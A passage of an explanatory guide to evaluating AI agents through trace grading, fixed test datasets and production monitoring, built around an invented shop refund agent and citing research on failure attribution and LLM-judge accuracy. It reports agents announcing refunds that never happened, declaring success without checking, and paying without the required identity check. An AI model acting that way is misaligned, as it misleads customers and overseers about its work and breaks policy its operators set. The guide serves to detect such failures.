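# Trace Grading, Dataset Evals and Production Monitoring: Choosing How to Evaluate an AI Agent as It Changes

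## What an agent run leaves behind, and the three places to judge it

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are software functions that look something up or change something. Companies use agents for customer support, programming, research and office administration. Agent evaluation means measuring whether an agent does its job, and whether it still does after someone changes it. A team can do this in three places, called evaluation surfaces: the recorded steps of single runs, a fixed set of test cases, and live use.

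Recording agents' runs is more common than evaluating them. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* (2026) cites a survey by LangChain, a maker of software for building agents, in which 89% of respondents had some way to observe their agents' runs. In the same survey, 52.4% ran evaluations on fixed cases before release, and 37.3% evaluated live traffic.

### The agent, its harness and the trace

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) uses "harness" to cover instructions, tools, routing, output requirements and validation checks. The term usually includes memory handling too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A score therefore applies to the two in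 combination, and a team that replaces either one has a different agent to test.

An example adapted from *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* is a support agent for an online shop. It has three tools, `lookup_order`, `verify_identity` and `issue_refund`, and shop policy requires an identity check before any refund. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The run leaves behind a trace, the full record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. Some authors call it a transcript or a trajectory. Each recorded step inside the trace, such as a single model call or tool call, is a span. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, as a course by Panaversity describes it, every span carries a start time, an end time and the identifier of its parent span, so the spans form a tree. An invented trace of the kettle run might look like this, leaving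 out the short model calls between the tools:

| Span | What went in | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund_agent` (parent of the rest) | Customer's complaint about order 4417 | The reply in the last row |
| `execute_tool lookup_order` | Order 4417 | Kettle, delivered, $38.00 |
| `execute_tool verify_identity` | Code sent to the customer's email | Match |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | Order 4417, $38.00 | "Request accepted" |
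| `chat` (final model call) | All of the above | "Your refund of $38.00 has been issued." |

The span names follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does. The conventions are still in development, and Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar warn in *AI Evals*, their guide for product teams, that vendors do not all use "trace" and "span" in the same sense. OpenTelemetry records the text of messages and system instructions only if a team opts in. Otherwise, the trace has timings, model names and token counts but not the text needed to grade a reply.

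### What the agent said and what happened

Suppose the payment service accepted the refund request and then dropped it. The agent told the customer that the refund was issued, but the shop's database holds no refund for order 4417. The outcome, meaning the state of the world after the run, contradicts the agent's reply. A reviewer who read only the conversation would pass this run and miss the failure that a query of the refunds table would reveal.

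An agent can also get the reply and the database right but skip a step. For example, it might look up the order, issue the refund and reply accurately without calling `verify_identity`. It would then have paid someone whose identity it never checked, and only the trace would show the missing step.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a real run in which the outcome was correct but the procedure was incomplete. An airline support agent scored a full 1.0 on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because the final database state and the agent's closing message both matched the expected ones. AgentPex, the paper's tool for checking traces against required procedures, also found the outcome correct, but it flagged that the agent had cancelled a reservation without fetching the record again to confirm the change. The missing step came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted, so the finding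 is only as reliable as that plan. The omission did no damage in this run, but tool calls can fail silently or return stale results. In the kettle case, checking the database again would have caught the lost refund before the agent announced it.

Some benchmarks check both an agent's words and the outcome of its work. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 420 office tasks across seven business functions and counted a pass only when a language check and a database check both succeeded. Across 124 configurations of model, harness and tool interface, the pass rate ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%.

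This kind of pass rate gives a team little help in fixing an agent. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), which scores its own trials mainly by comparing the final database with a correct one, calls task success a single bit that does not show where a run broke. Long runs can break at many points. If each of 20 steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole run succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

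### Tasks, trials and graders

A task is one test case, with inputs and success criteria. In the kettle example, the inputs are the customer's message and a test database containing order 4417. The criteria are that a $38.00 refund exists afterwards and that the identity check came before it.

A trial is one attempt at a task. Model outputs vary from run to run, so one trial is weak evidence. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Anthropic uses this calculation to argue that customer-facing agents need a measure of consistency as well as an average success rate.

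A grader scores a trace or an outcome, and a task can have several:

- A code grader runs a fixed check, such as a query against the refunds table; it is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a valid solution that its author did not foresee.
- A model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that follows a written rubric, for instance on whether the reply explained the refund clearly; it copes with open-ended answers, but its verdicts vary and a team has to compare them with human ones before relying on them.
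- A human grader, ideally someone who knows the shop's policy, reads the run and decides; this is the standard for the other two, and it is slow and expensive.

Practitioners differ on how strictly graders should check the steps an agent takes. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers missed, and prefers to grade what the agent produced. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* recommends an exact match when policy requires a specific sequence. The two positions are compatible for the refund agent. The shop requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund, so a grader should enforce that sequence. The policy doesn't forbid looking up the customer's order twice, so a grader shouldn't fail the agent for doing so.

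### Three surfaces, compared by three questions

The three places to judge an agent run differ in where the inputs come from, whether anyone knows a correct answer in advance, and whether the verdict comes before or after users feel the effects.

| Surface | Where the inputs come from | Correct answer in advance? | When the verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traces | Any run: prototype, test or live | Often none; the grader works from policy and judgement | Before users are affected for development runs, after for live ones |
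| Fixed dataset | The team picks them | Yes, as written success criteria | Before release |
| Live production runs | Users | Rarely | After the run has reached a user |

A dataset is a stored, versioned set of tasks that a team can run on any version of the agent. Because the inputs stay fixed, a difference in score is evidence of a change in the agent, once the team has allowed for chance. However, the team has to guess what matters. Husain and Shankar describe the sets that teams run on every change as small, often a hundred or so examples, purpose-built from core features, past bugs and known edge cases. An answer written in advance can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that on a τ²-bench booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the user a better result, but failed the test as written.

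In production, there is no reference answer for each customer's request. The team can still test rules that apply to every run. For example, an identity check must precede each refund, and every refund the agent announces must exist in the database. The second rule would catch the lost kettle refund, but only after the agent had told a customer something false. A check that blocks unverified refunds is a guardrail, which is part of the harness and prevents errors rather than measuring them.

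Recorded traces are the hardest of the three surfaces to separate from the others, since test runs and live runs both leave traces. Trace grading is distinct because the grader examines one run, or steps within it, to find where things went wrong. A team can do this on its first day with a prototype, before it has a dataset or any users.

OpenAI built products along similar lines. On 6 October 2025 it launched AgentKit, a set of tools for building and testing agents. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) says the company added datasets, trace grading, automated prompt optimisation and support for other providers' models to Evals, a testing product it had released the year before. Its developer guide, *Agent evals*, recommended trace grading for workflow-level errors, Datasets for building and improving tests easily, and Evals for larger runs, API access and tests against external models.

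That division only partly matches the three surfaces. Evals was for running tests at scale, and the guide included no separate tool for live monitoring. A team could partly monitor live use with logged traces. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes sending traces to an evaluation dashboard in bulk and filtering them by model, date range or tool calls. The same page distinguishes trace grading, which scores a trace, from trace evals, which use graded traces from many examples to compare versions. OpenAI has since wound down the Evals product, but a team can keep the same division of work with other software.

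### What can change an agent's behaviour

A team that never touches its refund agent can still find it behaving differently. There are five usual causes:

- a new model
- an edited prompt or tool
- a bug in the harness
- a change in an external service
- different users

Teams often choose a new model for its abilities, but a provider can also force them to switch by shutting down the old one. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for both. A shop whose refund agent runs on GPT-5 has to test a replacement by that date, even if it is happy with GPT-5. For preview models, the notice can be as short as two weeks.

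Changes to the harness can be harder to spot. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the underlying models:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence for much less waiting, and users turned out to dislike the trade.
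- On 26 March it shipped an optimisation that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.
- On 16 April it added a prompt instruction limiting the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression, but a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, included one with a 3% drop.

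The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff. Each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Its fixed tests had measured the loss from lower effort but not how much users would mind it, and the set it ran before the prompt change was too narrow to show the resulting drop.

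The owners of external services decide when to change them. If a payment provider started returning "accepted" before it had moved any money, an agent that used to report refunds correctly would start reporting some that never happened. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) studies these changes by testing agents on successive versions of the services behind their tools. It measures whether an agent discovers improvements and adapts when something gets worse.

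Users can change while the software stays the same. After a holiday, more of the shop's customers may want refunds on gifts that someone else ordered, and they will have to go through an identity check designed for buyers. A dataset written in the spring may not include any cases like this.

A team needs version numbers in its traces to tell these causes apart. OpenTelemetry has fields for the agent's version, the model the harness requested and the model that responded. The two models can differ because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated release such as "gpt-4-0613". *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* adds the versions of the prompt and tool definitions, as well as the final state of the environment. Recording that state lets a reviewer compare the agent's reply with the outcome long after the run.

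## Reading and grading traces to find out what goes wrong

A team with traces but no tests has to learn how its agent fails before it can measure how often it fails. Teams usually start with error analysis, in which someone reads traces, writes notes on them and sorts the notes into types. Husain and Shankar, who adapted the procedure from qualitative research, call it the most important activity in evaluation. In *AI Evals*, they report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in the projects they have worked on.

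### Error analysis, step by step

The team first gathers about 100 traces that cover different users and kinds of request. A coding agent can choose them by grouping similar traces and taking some from each group. If the product has no users yet, the team can write artificial requests and run them through the agent being evaluated.

Someone who knows the business then reads the traces and writes a free-form note about anything that went wrong. Husain and Shankar advise reading at least 30 traces before letting a model suggest problems, because its guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that take product knowledge to spot. They also advise starting with what the customer saw and checking the tool calls only if something seems wrong. This shortcut is risky for the refund agent, because a customer who gets $38 back without an identity check sees nothing wrong. The reader therefore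 has to check the tool calls in every run that moved money.

Initially, the reader notes only the first failure in each trace, because early errors often cause later ones. If the agent looks up the wrong order, it will probably refund the wrong amount and tell the customer something false, and fixing the lookup may correct all three errors. The reader describes the failure but doesn't diagnose its cause yet. Faults unrelated to the model also count. If a support agent says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader records the missing link even if the agent has no tool for fetching it.

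Next, the reader groups the notes into failure types, with a model's help if useful, and counts the traces in each. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* suggests five or six types and warns against labels such as `tool_problem`, which are too vague to test. A developer can tell what to test for from a label such as `missing_identity_verification`.

If an agent works through a regular sequence of steps, the team can also count where in the sequence it fails. They make a table with the last step that worked in the rows and the first step that failed in the columns. In one example from *AI Evals*, only two failures occurred at one transition but 12 occurred between writing a database query and running it, so that agent's developers would know to look there first.

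After the first 30 traces, a model can search the rest of the pool for more cases of the failures in the notes, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reader stops when new traces lead to no new failure types and no changes to the existing ones, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. If the hundredth trace still does either, the team adds more traces. Saturation is weak evidence about rare failures, because a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100 traces drawn at random.

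### Criteria drift

Reading traces also changes the reader's idea of good work, an effect known as criteria drift. Suppose the shop's policy is to hand certain refunds to a human, and a reviewer's initial checklist covers only whether the agent did so. The agent follows the policy, so the reviewer passes the runs. A few conversations later, the reviewer notices how frustrating the process is for customers and begins to count some of those runs as failures.

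*AI Evals* advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading traces, because reviewers who focus on ticking off items overlook problems that aren't on the list. Reviewers' judgments can also drift as they read, which makes their earliest labels unreliable. A reviewer whose standards have changed by the sixtieth trace should go back over the first few before counting anything.

Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it, partly because two engineers can read the same specification differently, and writing a test makes them agree on one reading. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this because, they argue, nobody can foresee all the ways a language model will fail. They make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like. For the refund agent, the shop can write a test for the identity check on the first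 day, but it probably can't say what makes a refusal considerate until someone has read a few refusals.

### Grading a run, a step or an order of steps

Once a failure type has a name, the team can look for it in other traces. A grader can score a whole run, a single step or the order of the steps, and the three can disagree. Take the version of the kettle run in which the agent never called `verify_identity`:

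| What the grader examines | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | A $38.00 refund exists and the reply reports it correctly | Pass |
| Single step | `issue_refund` received the right order and amount | Pass |
| Order of steps | An identity check came before the refund | Fail |

The run as a whole has to count as a failure, because shop policy forbade the refund.

*Evaluating AI Agents in Production* describes three ways to compare the tools that an agent called with an expected list. An exact match requires the same calls in the same sequence. An in-order match looks for the expected calls in the right relative order and ignores extra ones. An any-order match looks only for their presence. In the guide's sample code, the two looser rules return the share of the expected calls that they find. If the expected list is lookup, verify, refund, the code gives these scores:

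| Calls the agent made | Exact | In-order | Any-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup, verify, refund | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lookup, lookup, verify, refund | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| lookup, refund | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| lookup, refund, verify | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| lookup, refund, verify, refund | 0 | 1 | 1 |

None of the three rules quite fits the shop's policy. Exact matching fails an agent for a harmless second lookup. Any-order matching gives full marks to an agent that checked identity after paying. In-order matching gets both cases right, but it also gives full marks to the last run, in which the agent paid once before the check and once after it. Since all three rules compare only tool names, a run can pass even if `verify_identity` returned "no match" and the agent paid anyway.

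A better rule requires a successful `verify_identity` for the same customer before every `issue_refund`. A separate check should cover the arguments, because a $380 refund to a verified customer would satisfy this rule even if the amount were wrong.

### Path or outcome

Anthropic prefers grading outcomes, but that isn't enough when a step is itself a requirement. If every customer in the test data is genuine, outcome tests won't catch an agent that never checks identity, and the shop won't discover the problem until an impostor exploits it.

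Anthropic allows for this in its example of a refund test. The graders check the outcome (the ticket is resolved and the refund processed) and the tone of the conversation, but they also require calls to `verify_identity`, to a refund tool with an amount of at most 100, and to a tool that sends a confirmation. The disagreement is therefore about which steps to check.

One way to decide is to ask whether the shop would object to how the agent worked even if the result was right. It would object to a missing identity check, a missing approval from a manager, or a search through another customer's records, so the team should grade the path in those cases. The shop wouldn't care whether the agent looked up the order before or after reading the refund policy, so grading the outcome is enough there. Wasted effort falls in between. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* suggests flagging identical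 calls that an agent makes more than twice, and a team can count these without failing the run.

Partial credit needs the same care. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit makes sense for measuring progress towards a goal but less sense for prohibitions, since an agent shouldn't be able to make up for an unverified refund with a kind reply. In the table above, the run with no identity check scored 0.67, so a team with a pass mark of 0.6 would pass it.

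A shop can also avoid the dispute by adding a guardrail that makes the refund tool reject any request without a recent identity check. If the agent skips the check, the refund fails, and an outcome test catches the error.

### Published lists of failure types

Researchers have drawn up general lists of the ways agents fail, and a team short of time may be tempted to borrow one. A common reference is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for systems in which several agents work together. According to *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, they annotated over 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. The types fall into three groups:

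- faults in the system's design, such as vague roles
- misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another told it
- poor verification, such as declaring success without checking the result

Three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can evidently apply the types consistently, but the types may not fit every system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private, whereas the systems MAST was based on shared a workspace. Some of the failures it found have no counterpart in MAST, including one where agents never discover that another agent has the ability they need. Three MAST types, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't arise in its setting.

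A label also doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST types to failed and successful runs of agents built on newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so it is a plausible cause. Repeated steps were common in both groups, at 71% and 59%. Someone who had read only failed runs might have spent time removing repetition, although some of it may be a normal part of exploring a problem. This is a good reason to include successful runs in error analysis, and another reason not to fail a run for an untidy path.

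*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends deriving the first list of failure types from the traces of one's own system. This is clearly right for the refund agent, because "refunded without an identity check" is far easier to test than MAST's type for disobeying the task specification.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

Reading traces takes a long time, so researchers have tried using models to find the faults. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts mark the responsible agent and step in each. Their dataset, Who&When, holds 184 annotated failures. The experts took about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15–30% of their annotations.

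A run can contain several mistakes, and some do no lasting harm. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. In their notation, Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ^(i,t) is how the run would have gone if agent i had acted correctly at step t. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive when Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

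The researchers tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find that mistake. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw an error, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for naming the exact step, at 14.2%, but guessing at random would have averaged about 12%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods fell to nearly zero. Naming the agent doesn't help with a refund system that has only one, so the accuracy for naming the step is the relevant figure there.

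The methods did better on less precise questions. On logs from the one hand-built system in the dataset, the method that reads the whole log at once located the error to within five steps 43% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also asked which agent caused the most failures in that system, and all three methods picked the same agent as the experts. Counts over many runs can therefore be useful even when individual verdicts are poor, although one system is thin evidence for this.

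In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) gave models the broader task of finding every error in a trace and naming its type. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces from a web research agent and a programming agent, taking 30–40 minutes per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and type of 18% of the errors in the research traces and 5% in the programming traces. Length was part of the difficulty. The programming traces were too long for three of the eight models to take as input, and the longest research trace had more than seven million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

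In TRAIL, too, rating a trace overall was easier than locating and classifying its errors. On the research traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had under 5% joint accuracy on error location and type, but its overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.74 with those of the human annotators, the highest of the eight models. A judge may be able to identify bad runs even when it can't locate the faults in them.

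Current models are far stronger than those in either study, so the percentages are out of date as estimates of today's results. Researchers also disagree about what counts as the faulty step, and that problem will remain as models improve. Suppose a customer complains about order 4417, but the agent looks up order 4471, which is a toaster, and refunds it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the faulty step is the lookup. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead chooses the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Here that is the refund, because after the lookup the agent could still have noticed that the toaster didn't match the complaint. A team using the first definition might improve lookups, while one using the second might have the agent compare the order with the complaint before any payment. A team might want both repairs, and *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty steps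 and several failure types in one run.

The newest methods rely less on asking a general-purpose model to read the log. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a lightweight system that gives each step an error score without generating text. The system found the faulty step in Who&When more accurately than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Another approach trains a small model on failures with known causes. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites AgenTracer, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way. Its developers obtained the failures by injecting faults into runs and by replaying failed runs with corrections. Methods that depend on a language model's own reasoning still have trouble with long traces, according to *DCFA* (2026).

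Software can't find every failure by filtering for crashes, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed multi-agent runs often finish without any error signal. It also used three extra LLM judges to classify the causes of failures, and they disagreed. The judges saw only the system's final response and the correct answer, which makes their disagreement less surprising, but teams that grade causes from final answers alone could have the same problem.

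For now, the best use of automatic fault-finding is to choose which traces, and which parts of them, a person should read first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that even a complete trace can support several explanations of a failure. The only way to confirm one is to change the suspected step and run the agent again.

### Macro evals: patterns across many traces

An agent in regular use produces more traces than anyone can read, even when a model flags the suspicious parts. In May 2026, OpenAI and the consulting firm Slalom published a worked example of what they call macro evals, which look for patterns across many graded traces. It simulates a carmaker whose agents decide whether customers' orders for electric vehicles can go ahead. An orchestrating agent passes work to specialists in areas such as pricing, compliance, supply and factory routing. The simulation produced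 992 usable traces from 1,000 invented orders.

The analysis has four stages:

1. **Grade each run.** Five rubrics cover the quality of the final decision, compliance with policy, the choice of specialists, awareness of market changes, and whether the agents asked for human review when they should. The quality of the final decision failed most often.
2. **Summarise and group.** Software condenses each trace into a short document with the type of order, the handovers between agents, the findings and the ending. It turns the documents of the flagged runs into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other, and looks for dense clusters. Among the resulting patterns were rerouted deliveries, pricing drift and mismatched wheels and trim.
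3. **Rank the patterns.** An impact score multiplies how common a pattern is by a measure of its frequency weighted by severity. A second number, lift, divides a pattern's share of one type of order by its share of all the clustered runs. If rerouting made up 30% of the runs with a substitute supplier and 10% of the runs overall, its lift would be 3.
4. **Look for suspects.** For the top pattern, the software starts from the point where a problem became visible and works backwards. It scores earlier events by closeness to that point (weight 0.4), recurrence across similar runs (0.3), position as a link between parts of the run (0.2) and the role of the agent or tool (0.1).

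The suspect score gives an engineer a short list of handovers and tool calls to inspect, instead of hundreds of traces to read in full. OpenAI states that the score does not prove cause.

Two of the design choices would cause trouble for the refund agent. The first is the summary, because the clustering can find only what the summary contains. If the summary left out the order of the tool calls, unverified refunds would never form their own group. The second is the severity weight, which the example bases on how a run ended: 1 for completed, 2 for sent to review, and 3 for blocked or failed. An unverified refund that went through would count as completed and get the lowest weight, and if such refunds were rare, they would rank even lower. A shop that used this method would have to set severity by the type of failure and check separately for the few failures it can't tolerate.

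Eight runs have no trace because they ended before the system wrote a record. Grading traces in live use may therefore miss the worst failures.

### Failure rates and comparisons between versions

The counts from error analysis don't measure how often the agent fails in production. Failures are over-represented because the team chose its pool for variety and then searched for more cases of known failures. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations a month, made up of 9,000 questions about deliveries, where it fails 1% of the time, and 1,000 refunds, where it fails 20% of the time. Its true failure rate is 2.9%, but the expected rate in a varied pool with 50 conversations of each kind is 10.5%.

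The counts still help the team decide what to fix first. To estimate how often a failure occurs, the team needs a random sample, or at least a record of how likely each run was to be chosen, so that it can correct for the selection. It also needs to know how often its grader is wrong, because a grader that misses half of the unverified refunds will make them look half as common.

Comparing two versions of an agent on live traces is harder still, since each version met different customers. Suppose that the shop changes its prompt just before a holiday, and afterwards sees more requests for refunds on gifts, which are harder to handle:

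| | Ordinary refunds | Gift refunds | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 18 failures in 900 (2%) | 20 failures in 100 (20%) | 38 failures in 1,000 (3.8%) |
| New prompt | 6 failures in 600 (1%) | 60 failures in 400 (15%) | 66 failures in 1,000 (6.6%) |

The new prompt fails less often on both gift and ordinary refunds, yet its overall failure rate is much higher. Even a perfect grader with a complete set of traces would produce these totals. The shop could compare the prompts fairly here because it separated gifts from ordinary refunds, but it can't do that for differences it hasn't noticed. To keep those from affecting the comparison, it has to give both versions the same requests.

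## Checking that a grader can be trusted

Comparing two versions of an agent on the same requests is fair only if the grader is equally accurate on both versions. Trace grading, dataset evals and production monitoring all depend on graders, so a team has to test a grader before trusting its scores.

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend testing a code grader on at least one example that should pass and one that should fail for every condition. For the shop's identity rule, the examples would include a run with a successful check, a run with no check, and a run where the check returned "no match" and the agent paid anyway. An LLM judge is harder to test, because nobody can tell from its prompt how it will grade a particular reply.

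### Comparing a judge with an expert

Suppose error analysis finds that the agent sometimes refuses a refund without explaining why. Code can't easily recognise an adequate explanation, so the shop wants a judge to check for one. Husain and Shankar advise collecting 100 to 200 examples for each failure type and having a trusted expert label each example pass or fail. The shop can reuse labels from its error analysis if it rechecks the early ones for criteria drift.

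The team divides the examples into three sets:

- **Training (10–20%).** These examples can go into the judge's prompt.
- **Development (40–45%).** The team compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's, revises the prompt and tries again.
- **Test (40–45%).** Nobody looks at these until the judge is finished.

The test set is necessary because each revision fits the judge a little more closely to the development examples. After many revisions, the judge may do well on those examples and badly on new ones. If it does badly on the test set, the team has to go back to development and then find a new test set.

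Husain and Shankar also suggest 30 to 50 passing and 30 to 50 failing examples in each of the development and test sets. That takes at least 120 labels, not counting the training set, so a team with only 100 can't follow all of this advice. With 200, the shop could use 40 for training and put 40 passes and 40 failures in each of the other sets.

When the judge and the expert disagree, the judge's prompt may be at fault, but the judge may also lack a document it needs, or the expert's label may be wrong. Husain and Shankar say the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error. They recommend using a separate judge for each kind and showing each judge only the relevant parts of the trace. The shop's judge needs the conversation and the refund policy, but probably not the payment logs. Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information.

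### Why agreement isn't enough

If 5% of refusals are unexplained, a judge that passes everything will agree with the expert 95% of the time but miss every unexplained refusal. The catch rate (the share of real failures that the judge flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good runs that it flags) are more informative than agreement.

Judges with the same overall accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recorded runs of agents operating phone apps. On one group of tasks, judges built on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both 88.8% accurate. The GPT-5.2 judge wrongly failed 24% of the successful runs, compared with 6% for the Qwen judge. The paper's figures imply that the GPT-5.2 judge wrongly passed about 3% of the failed runs, compared with about 14% for the Qwen judge. A team worried about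 missed failures would choose the GPT-5.2 judge, but a team with little time to review flagged runs might choose the Qwen judge.

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. If 10 of 1,000 runs are failures, it will catch eight of them and also flag about 50 good runs.

### From flagged runs to a failure rate

The share of runs that a judge flags includes its false alarms and leaves out the failures it missed:

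observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

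Suppose the shop's judge flags 12% of 1,000 refusals. In the test set, it caught 32 of 40 failures (80%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 40 good runs (5%). The true failure rate is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%, so about 93 refusals were unexplained. The judge caught 75 of them and wrongly flagged 45 good ones, which makes 120 flags.

With these error rates, the raw figure overstates the failure rate when fewer than 20% of runs fail and understates it when more do. The formula can give an impossible answer. If the judge had flagged only 4% of runs, the estimate would be −1.3%, which suggests that the failure is too rare for this judge to measure.

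The 80% and the 5% are also estimates, each from 40 runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that combines the uncertainty in all three rates. For the shop, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 17%, so 9.3% means very little on its own.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Two false alarms in 40 are compatible with a long-run rate from about 1% to 17%, and at 12% every flag could be a false alarm. Labeling more good runs would therefore help most. If 20 of 400 good runs were flagged, the interval would shrink to about 5–14%. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels, the team would label nearly four good runs for every failure in this case. Husain and Shankar recommend equal numbers, which is better for improving a judge because the team needs to see both kinds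 of mistake.

A team can also find an interval by simulation. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, GPT-5.4 labeled 65,704 pairs of review items as similar or not similar. The researchers redrew the sample of papers and the two error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

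If the shop's expert labelled 80 random refusals without the judge, a failure rate of 9.3% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is narrower than the judge's interval. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on human votes between chatbot answers, and none of the seven judges they tried beat direct labelling, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A shop that needs a failure rate only once is probably better off labelling a random sample by hand. A judge is more useful for finding individual failures or for grading new runs every week without new labels, but weekly grading assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same.

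### When the error rates change

The correction still works if failures become more common in production than in the test set. It uses the judge's error rate on bad runs and its error rate on good runs, and neither depends on how common failures are.

However, the kinds of run may also change. Suppose the shop's test set contains mostly refusals of late returns, and after the holiday the agent refuses many gift refunds, with longer explanations that lead the judge to make more mistakes. If this raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%, the same 12% of runs flagged would imply a failure rate of 5.6%, but a shop still using the old error rates would report 9.3%. To notice the change, the shop needs its expert to label some recent production runs.

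Comparisons between versions are even less reliable, because the judge may grade one version less accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded zero.

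The correction made matters worse because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, known as Youden's J, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. J is the denominator of the correction formula, so a low value magnifies any error in the numerator. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide.

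The best method Fiedler tried starts from human labels on each model's own answers and refines the estimate with the judge's verdicts. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates, J for each model and the difference in J, all with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between models. For the shop, this means labelling some runs from both the old and new prompts before trusting a judge to choose between them.

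### How accurate judges are on agent runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with expert reviews of 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. Even the most precise judge was wrong about roughly 30% of the runs it passed. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders passed only 56% of the successful runs. One rejected a correct answer about Acadia National Park because the agent replied in a full sentence instead of giving only the park's name.

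These errors were large enough to change which agent came out ahead. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, the agents had these success rates:

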